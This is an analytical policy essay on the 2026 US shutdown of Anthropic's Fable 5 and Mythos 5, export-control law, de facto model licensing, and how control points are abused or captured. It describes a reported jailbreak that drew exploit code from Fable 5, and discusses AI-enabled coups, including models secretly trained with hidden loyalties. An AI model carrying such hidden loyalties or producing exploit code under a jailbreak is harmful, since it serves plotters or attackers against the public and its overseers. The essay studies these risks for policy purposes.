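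At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but the order covered a French engineer on a temporary visa in Boston and not an American in Paris. Many requests come from business software that thousands of employees share, so Anthropic can't see which employee sent each one. American export law allows civil penalties without proof of intent, so serving even one foreigner by mistake could have been a violation. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening and left its other models running.

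The blanket shutdown also meant that the order hurt American customers, which helped Anthropic's side of the argument. Nobody has shown that Anthropic chose a blanket shutdown for that reason, and it could hardly have sorted all its users in one evening.

### What each side said about the jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown a jailbreak enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and ordered the shutdown only after the company refused.

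The government's concern was understandable. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept Mythos's abilities from the public. An official who heard from a large and competent company that the safeguards had failed might reasonably want to act before a foreign intelligence service tried the same thing.

Anthropic replied that the technique essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its first statement did not mention that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June and said that every other model it tested could do the same, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

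If those tests are right, the order didn't keep the ability that had alarmed officials from anyone, because people could still get it from Kimi, which an order to Anthropic couldn't affect. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and neither Amazon nor the government has published the original report. Some observers suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's decision in March to label it a supply chain risk. The public evidence doesn't show whether they were right.

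### What users and allies lost

Most users could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model the same evening. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. A similar order against a two-year-old model would do much more damage.

The most exposed businesses had software that automatically adopted Anthropic's newest model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to search their internal tools for hidden connections to the two models and to find out which foreign employees could reach them. Steptoe wrote in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* that global firms might have to decide which tools each lawyer could use based on citizenship.

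Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes AI tools for lawyers, had developers in Canada. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It also called Fable 5 integral to building and running its platform, which seems a strong claim because the model was released three days before the shutdown.

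The order treated allies and adversaries alike. It covered the British institute that had helped test Fable 5, and foreign companies that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, pointed out that the same government was willing to sell advanced chips to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defence think tank RUSI saw a broader shift, with decisions about who may use these models moving from open politics into national security.

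### When access returned, and on what terms

Published dates for the end of the shutdown differ by a day because writers use different events to mark it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, the nineteenth day. Rasser says access returned on 30 June, while Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* reports a nineteen-day shutdown. Mythos 5 came back earlier for a group of American organisations that the government approved on 26 June. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud may have waited past 1 July, because Anthropic promised only to reconnect those services as quickly as possible.

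Some websites also reported that Fable 5 had returned around 18 June with nationality checks. TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* repeats this, but Anthropic's timeline lists no such return. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which had published the claim, withdrew it on 22 June because it couldn't substantiate it.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, at the price of more false alarms in routine programming. It also made several wider commitments:

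- to give government testers earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- to work towards a common, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic did not call these conditions for lifting the order, and some of them continued earlier work. But on 26 June Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations and mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work on security assessments, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The government thus got more than the repair of one jailbreak. It had considerable leverage because Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public, and a long shutdown could have scared off investors.

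### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The new question was whether a foreigner receives an export by sending a request to a computer in the United States and getting an answer.

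*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, gives reasons to doubt that it is. Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item, or merely having potential access to it, isn't necessarily a release, and people using Fable 5 never see its weights or source code.

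The government could answer that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the replies, much as Anthropic accused the Chinese developers of doing. The essay compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An expert can work backwards from object code to the source code with a lot of effort, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code.

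The letter's legal citations also fit its scope poorly. Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the licence requirement to foreigners from every country. It did not explain what military-intelligence use it had in mind.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He thought export law clearly covered the weights, but those never leave Anthropic's computers. Controlling them would therefore mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. He also suggested that some answers might count as controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to build hacking tools. But the letter, which Bloomberg published the day after he wrote, restricted the models themselves and not particular answers.

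Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the broader case for the government that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern technology with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. This is a good argument for having such a power, but a weaker argument that Congress had already granted it. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act because export controls had not traditionally covered the use of software over the internet. But the bill isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

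Legion sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded both the export control law and the president's emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government lifted the order a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide. No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful, so officials could issue another on the same grounds.

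### How a narrower order could have worked

The episode showed that hosted models can be a chokepoint. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, so the security teams using it had no equal substitute. The order also took effect within hours, whereas export controls on chips do not shut off chips already delivered. The chokepoint was weaker for most users of Fable 5, because they could switch to other models.

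It was also far too broad. Officials wanted to keep one dangerous ability away from hostile foreigners, but they stopped everyone from using either model for anything. Several narrower measures were possible, at least in principle.

| Measure | What it would have needed | Who would have lost access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block all security-related requests to Fable 5 | A stricter filter | Programmers whose requests resembled hacking | The jailbreak might have worked on the stricter filter too |
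| Suspend accounts that used the technique | Stored requests and a description of the technique | Those accounts | It acts only after somebody has tried |
| Restrict Fable 5 to verified accounts | Identity documents, or employers vouching for their staff | Everyone not yet verified | Stolen and borrowed accounts |
| Block named countries and their companies | Internet addresses, billing and ownership records | Users in those countries | Virtual private networks and shell companies |

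Blocking by country would have added little, because Anthropic already refused customers in China and Russia. Disabling the single ability looks much more promising. Fable 5 already sent requests blocked by its filters to Opus 4.8, so most users would have noticed only that some answers came from a weaker model. A cruder filter, perhaps with a team of outside testers trying to break it, could have covered the two weeks or so that Anthropic took to put a precise fix in place.

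Verified accounts would have let trusted security teams keep working while everyone else waited. OpenAI had introduced a version of this in February 2026, giving verified users wider access to its models' cybersecurity abilities. Providers have to verify users before an emergency, because none can examine millions of passports in one evening. But even a perfect nationality check would have cut off a British hospital's security team and let in an American criminal.

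These measures would not have satisfied Lutnick's letter, which prohibited foreigners from using Fable 5 without a licence, because a stricter filter would still have let them use it. The shutdown was therefore so broad both because of how the order was written and because Anthropic lacked identity checks. A better order would have named the capability that caused concern, given Anthropic the evidence, set a deadline for the fix, and required a full recall if the fix failed.

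### Voluntary review before release

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a gentler process. As Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes it, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of a new model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

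The order doesn't define a trusted partner or specify when everyone else gets the model. The 30 days of review come before release to the partners, although news reports often described them as coming before public release. A model could therefore, in theory, stay with the partners indefinitely. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

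On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned to release them openly that day and called the change "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

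Adam Conner argues that these events amount to licensing (Conner 2026). He makes the case in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, and more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He writes that no single step created a licence, but officials now decide which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. A company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's model will find it hard to refuse a request.

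Conner works for a liberal think tank that is highly critical of Trump, but conservatives have reached the same conclusion. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer at a right-leaning think tank says they predicted an involuntary approval system when Trump signed the order. Tillipman's *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) points out that federal agencies can also apply pressure by making the review a condition of their contracts.

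"Licensing" fairly describes what happened that summer, because within a month two leading developers needed the government's agreement to put their newest models on general sale. The evidence is weaker than the word suggests, though. The government shut down Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, not because Anthropic had refused a review, and nobody has publicly shown that officials punished a company for declining to take part. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate. An ordinary licensing system would treat developers better in some respects, because an applicant would normally know the criteria and could appeal a refusal.

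### What officials have disclosed since

The White House said it had finished the framework for these reviews by its 1 August deadline, but it would not disclose the contents (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Officials went over it with selected companies on 4 August and planned to show it only to participants (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Allied governments didn't know whether they could count as trusted partners. In October, Conner still considered it an open question which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

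The Protect Democracy Project, an American non-profit, requested the records on 7 August and then sued for them. The government released 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

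The government had to supply an index of the records it withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Officials withheld it partly under an exemption that protects the government's internal deliberations, which is harder to defend if this is the text they discussed with companies four days later.

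Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But that doesn't explain why officials can't say which models need a review, how long officials have to decide, or whether a developer can appeal.

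## How holders of control points abuse them or are captured

Governments have used older control points to coerce foreigners, punish opponents at home, and get private companies to do what officials had no legal power to do themselves. Industries have turned regulators to their own advantage, and spies have taken over the equipment. When officials keep the criteria for a review secret, outsiders can't tell whether the officials apply them honestly.

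### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump used his emergency sanctions powers against the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and genocide. Three months earlier, its judges had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. The Trump administration argued that the court had no authority over the United States or Israel because neither is a member. The court claims authority over crimes committed on a member's territory, and it counts Palestine as a member.

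The first official on the list was the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider, and that his British bank accounts were frozen. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process leading to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", but had never stopped serving the court itself. The AP and Microsoft agree that Khan lost the service, but who decided this is disputed. Microsoft later told the New York Times that the decision came out of consultation with the court, and that it had not suspended the email of four judges whom the United States sanctioned that June.

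Nobody has shown that an American official asked Microsoft to close the account. The sanctions made Khan a risky customer, and the company and the court had to decide what to do about him, much as banks do with sanctioned clients. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled a hotel booking he had made in France. By December, the sanctions list included eleven of the court's officials.

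These officials had almost nowhere to challenge the sanctions. They could ask the Treasury to take them off the list, but the Treasury also enforces the sanctions. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the government from enforcing the order against two American human rights advocates who worked with the court, because it probably violated their freedom of speech. The ruling did not help the foreign officials, whose sanctions were still in force at the end of the year.

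Drezner argues that states that abuse a hub risk losing their central position, and that China weakened its own leverage by withholding rare earths from Japan in 2010. But China still had enough leverage to use rare earths against the United States in 2025, so this loss of leverage can be slow and partial.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

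At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats this account as undisputed. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

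Congress created this power in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military computer systems. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A 2018 law defines the risk more broadly, and Hegseth used both laws. Anthropic is the only American company to have received the label, according to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

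The Pentagon's case rested mainly on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. This was apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to press reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael later added that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to the two limits. If so, his objection was reasonable, because a commander can't wait for a supplier to respond.

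Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data. It said it did not object to the operation Michael cited and had no way to interfere with a model after delivering it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Two federal courts have since disagreed about why Hegseth acted. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She thought three facts did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Michael wrote his memo after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Within weeks, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's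 new Mythos model for cybersecurity.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, which reviews designations under the 2018 law, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even if Anthropic can't alter a delivered model, it trains each new version and could build in limits that stop Claude from doing a military task. The majority also held that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, didn't think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

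The majority's point about new versions is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else, which Lin agreed it was free to do. But that point doesn't explain why a firm that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its payroll. That part of Hegseth's announcement looks most like punishment, and Lin struck it down.

The designation under the 2018 law still stands. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the court probably would. Congress may also step in. A defence bill under discussion in July would have stopped the Pentagon from labelling a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

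Anthropic could afford to object, but a small developer would probably have signed the contract. Anthropic claims the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The appeals court refused its April request to suspend the designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

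### Pressure without an order

Anthropic at least had a signed decision to challenge. Officials can also pressure a private company informally, which leaves the target with no formal decision to appeal.

In November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. Within ten days, Amazon had stopped hosting its website, and PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped processing its donations. These companies had the power to drop customers so that they could keep criminals off their systems. PayPal pointed to a State Department letter describing WikiLeaks' activities as illegal, but the department had sent that letter to WikiLeaks, not to PayPal, and no court had convicted WikiLeaks of a crime. Amazon acted after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff contacted it, but said it did so because WikiLeaks had breached its terms of service.

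In January 2011 the US Treasury said it didn't have enough evidence to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list. The payment companies' blockade was therefore something close to a sanction that the government could not justify under its own rules. WikiLeaks said the blockade destroyed 95 per cent of its revenue, though outsiders could not easily check that figure. WikiLeaks had no government order to challenge in court, so its Icelandic payment processor, DataCell, sued Visa's local partner for breach of contract. DataCell won in Iceland's Supreme Court in April 2013, more than two years after the blockade began.

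The card networks may have just wanted to stay out of trouble, without any request from the government. Operation Choke Point, which the Justice Department started in 2013, is better documented. The department tried to stop fraudulent merchants by investigating the banks that processed their payments, and it subpoenaed more than 50 banks and payment companies. Some of them deserved to be investigated. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina, for example, paid $1.2 million to settle allegations that it had ignored obvious signs of fraud.

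The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, published a list of "high-risk" merchants that put gun dealers and payday lenders alongside Ponzi schemes. Payday lenders make small, expensive loans, which are legal in many states. Both groups complained that banks were dropping them because officials disapproved of their business.

Official reviews reached different conclusions:

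- Republican staff on the House oversight committee concluded in May 2014 that the Justice Department was trying to choke off lawful businesses.
- The Justice Department's own ethics office found in 2015 that its lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful lenders, although some had written disparagingly about payday lending.
- The FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had played only a minor part and had not used the list to single out banks. But some FDIC officials had discouraged banks from dealing with payday lenders.

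The first review was partisan, and the other two came from inside the agencies under suspicion. But the reviews conflict less than they appear to. A bank that received a subpoena and saw a customer's trade on a list of risky merchants had reason to close the account without being ordered to, so lawful businesses could suffer even if no prosecutor intended it. The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014, and the Justice Department declared the operation over in August 2017.

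American law now gives victims of such pressure more help. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the National Rifle Association, ruling that officials may not threaten private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. But the victim has to prove the threat. If a minister phoned a model provider and the provider then closed a newspaper's account, citing its terms of service, the newspaper might never learn about the call. The same problem applies to the private registers of trusted AI agents that card networks now run.

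### What the AI industry wants from regulators

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves, and that it is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit. A few firms that each stand to gain millions are more likely to organise than millions of customers who each lose a few dollars. According to Stigler, control over who can enter the market is one of the things established firms want most.

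An AI check could protect large companies from smaller competitors without banning anyone. Suppose a safety review costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the review, but a start-up with $50 million would spend 40 per cent. The large company gains overall if the start-ups that give up would have taken more than $20 million of its profit. It could gain more by persuading officials to adopt its own internal tests as the standard, or by lending them the only experts who understand those tests.

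Something like this happened with European privacy law, apparently without anyone planning it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites just after the law took effect in 2018. The sites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by 15 per cent. Concentration among those suppliers rose by 17 per cent, and Google gained market share relative to its smaller rivals.

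AI companies' behaviour fits Stigler's theory less well. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, but the next month Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. But the California safety law that Anthropic had just supported puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens Anthropic and largely spares small rivals. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend against strict state rules, which a company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would be unlikely to fund.

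Capture can also mean keeping the rules weak, which Stigler's theory neglects. In a 2024 study, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, most of whom worried about companies setting the agenda and lobbying. They mainly feared that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with skewed priorities. These are opinions from a small sample, but they are consistent with how companies have spent their money.

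The two forms of capture call for different precautions. Exempting small firms keeps a check from becoming a barrier to entry, but it doesn't help if an overseer never uses the check against the largest firms. Money can also distort a government's motives, as with the US government's share of Nvidia's chip sales.

### Wiretaps in the wrong hands

Someone the holder has never dealt with can also capture a control point. Telephone companies build wiretapping into their networks so that police with a warrant can listen to a suspect's calls. The exchange copies the call and sends the copy to the police.

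In 2004, around the time of the Athens Olympics, intruders installed software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges. The software switched on wiretapping functions that the manufacturer, Ericsson, had included in an earlier upgrade. Vodafone had not yet bought the management software that the police would have used to order taps, so no one was looking for taps. The intruders sent copies of calls to prepaid mobile phones. Their roughly 100 targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers, and journalists.

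The targets could not object because they did not know they were targets. Vodafone found the software in March 2005 only because a botched update by the intruders had stopped some text messages from arriving. The company removed it at once, which probably alerted the intruders and made them harder to trace. The Greek public found out in February 2006, and the country's communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million that year. In 2015 a Greek judge issued an arrest warrant for a former American embassy official, but no court appears to have convicted anyone.

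A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had penetrated several companies and reached the companies' systems for court-ordered taps. The next month the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had copied information about police requests and obtained private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics.

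The public evidence doesn't show whether the hackers used the wiretapping systems to listen to those people. But even a list of police requests would be valuable, because Beijing could learn from it which of its spies the FBI was watching. In December 2024 the cybersecurity agency advised senior officials to use end-to-end encrypted apps, whose messages the wiretapping systems can't read. American regulators ruled in January 2025 that the 1994 law required companies to secure their networks, but withdrew the ruling that November.

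The Greek case is the more worrying precedent for AI, because Vodafone lost control of a function it wasn't using. A model provider's store of flagged conversations or the signing key for a chip licensing scheme would attract the same kind of intruder.

### Could control over AI help someone seize power?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought consider a much larger abuse, the use of AI to seize a country. Coup leaders have always needed many other people to cooperate. In August 1991, for instance, a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials a coup needs, and would not refuse unless somebody had designed it to.

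They see three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace people in the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only him. An insider at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve his own interests, and governments might then deploy it widely without knowing. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone could respond. The argument depends on AI becoming much more capable than the systems armies and ministries use today, and on machines being able to replace police and soldiers. Nobody can test it on past cases, but it doesn't require the AI itself to want power, which makes it easier to believe.

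An oversight chokepoint could make such a plot harder. Outside testers might find a model's hidden loyalty before a government bought it, and a cloud company might notice that a developer was using far more computing power than its public products needed. But a chokepoint could also help the plotters, because whoever controls it could deny AI to the courts, newspapers and opposition parties that might resist. And when officials and a developer choose together who gets a powerful model early, as under the American review scheme of June 2026, they create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about, even if their reasons are good.

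A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose $N$ organisations could each attempt a seizure of power, and each has a small probability $p$ of succeeding. A chokepoint stops a fraction $s$ of those attempts but adds a probability $h$ that its holder succeeds by using it. The total risk falls only if

$$h < s\,N\,p.$$

With five organisations, a 1 per cent chance for each, and a chokepoint that stops 60 per cent of attempts, the right-hand side is 3 per cent. Nobody knows the true values, but the formula shows why it matters so much who holds the chokepoint. If the most likely plotter is a president who also controls the chokepoint, the chokepoint won't stop him, so $s$ is small and $h$ is large. If the holder is a body that no president or company can command, $s$ may be large and $h$ small.

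The Pentagon dispute is a small-scale version of this problem. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans was a modest obstacle to one kind of state abuse. An "any lawful use" standard is a weaker obstacle, because the executive branch often decides for itself what is lawful until a court intervenes. But Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military decisions, and nobody elected its executives. A company that can build limits into an army's AI for good reasons could also do so for bad ones. In *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026), Ross Douthat sees one path towards nationalisation "in all but name" and another towards companies effectively taking over government.

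Controls that only let their holder observe seem less dangerous if abused than controls that let the holder cut others off. An inspector who can see how a developer uses its best model can warn a parliament, but can't use that access to shut down the parliament's own systems. Surveillance is still dangerous, because a would-be dictator would want to know what his opponents are asking their AI models.

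### Powers that already exist and powers that don't

Rasser sees the risk of capture as a reason to build oversight chokepoints. He proposes an American agency to review AI security, and expects critics to object that industry or politicians would capture it. But without such an agency, he argues, private companies' unchecked claims decide what the public can use, which he calls "the very definition of capture". His main example is the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed an unconfirmed report from Amazon, a developer of rival models.

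His reply is persuasive about powers that already exist. American officials didn't need a chokepoint built for AI to cut off Khan, designate Anthropic or suspend Fable 5. They used sanctions, procurement and export laws that Congress had written for other purposes. Those powers would remain if Congress refused to create an AI agency, as would a card network's ability to drop a customer. Creating an agency wouldn't by itself remove them either, but if it published its criteria, people would at least have something to appeal against.

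The reply is much weaker where the control point would create a new power. The intruders in Athens could easily listen to the prime minister because Ericsson had already built wiretapping functions into the exchange. A provider of hosted models can already refuse a request, so rules about when it may do so add little danger. But nobody today can remotely stop every advanced AI chip in another country, and a scheme of renewable licences would give someone that ability. Its supporters would have to show that the scheme would prevent more harm than a hostile president, a captured regulator or a thief with the signing key could cause with it.

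## How users replace the systems that others control

A hospital could lose its AI service whether the party controlling the chokepoint is honest or abusive. It can prepare by keeping a second provider ready or by running an open-weight model. Its government can also build national computing capacity, share the cost of that capacity with other countries, or acquire a chokepoint of its own and bargain for access.

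| Option | Rough cost | Time needed | What the user still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second hosted provider | Mostly engineers' time | Days to months | Any government with authority over both providers |
| Open-weight model on rented chips | About $64 an hour for a very large model | Hours to start, longer to test | The cloud company |
| National computing capacity | $1 billion or more | One to five years | Foreign chips, and often foreign models |
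| Shared frontier developer | About $500 billion | About four years | The partners, and foreign chips |
| A chokepoint to bargain with | Billions of dollars | Often a decade or more | The other side's willingness to bargain |

### What a fallback costs

A second provider protects the hospital against a technical fault, a bankruptcy or a closed account, but not against a government that can direct both providers.

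An open-weight model on local computers covers that case too. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 32 Nvidia H100s at $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a full year. This is worth paying if

$$p \times d \times L > c,$$

where $p$ is the yearly chance of a shutdown, $d$ its length in days, $L$ the loss per day without a fallback, and $c$ the yearly cost of the fallback. Take a bank that would lose $2 million a day and expects any shutdown to last 18 days, as the one at Anthropic did in June 2026. At a 5 per cent chance a year, its expected loss is $1.8 million, about three times the cost of the fallback. At 1 per cent it is $360,000, and the bank might sensibly take the risk. It could also wait and rent chips once a shutdown began, but so would everyone else.

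### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each major open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the first closed model to reach its score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind by the same measure.

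This gap grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The gap also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves.

The gap in hacking ability looks wider. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch AI's October comparison of models on an index built from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

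Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos on three new networks about five months after Anthropic released Mythos in June.

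How far open models seem to lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. Rankings of the same model can also differ widely. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on another Artificial Analysis index, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. But it came 13th in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real sessions of agent work, as 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports for the Chinese news site IT Home.

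Any control that depends on hosting therefore doesn't last long. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 from foreigners. By 4 November, 145 days later, foreigners could download a model that did about as well on AISI's new tests, and no order to an American company could withdraw it. Uren (2026) had made this argument in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. "Moot" seems too strong, because defenders can use five months to fix their systems, but an overseer has to know beforehand what it wants done in that time.

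### The hardware an open-weight model needs

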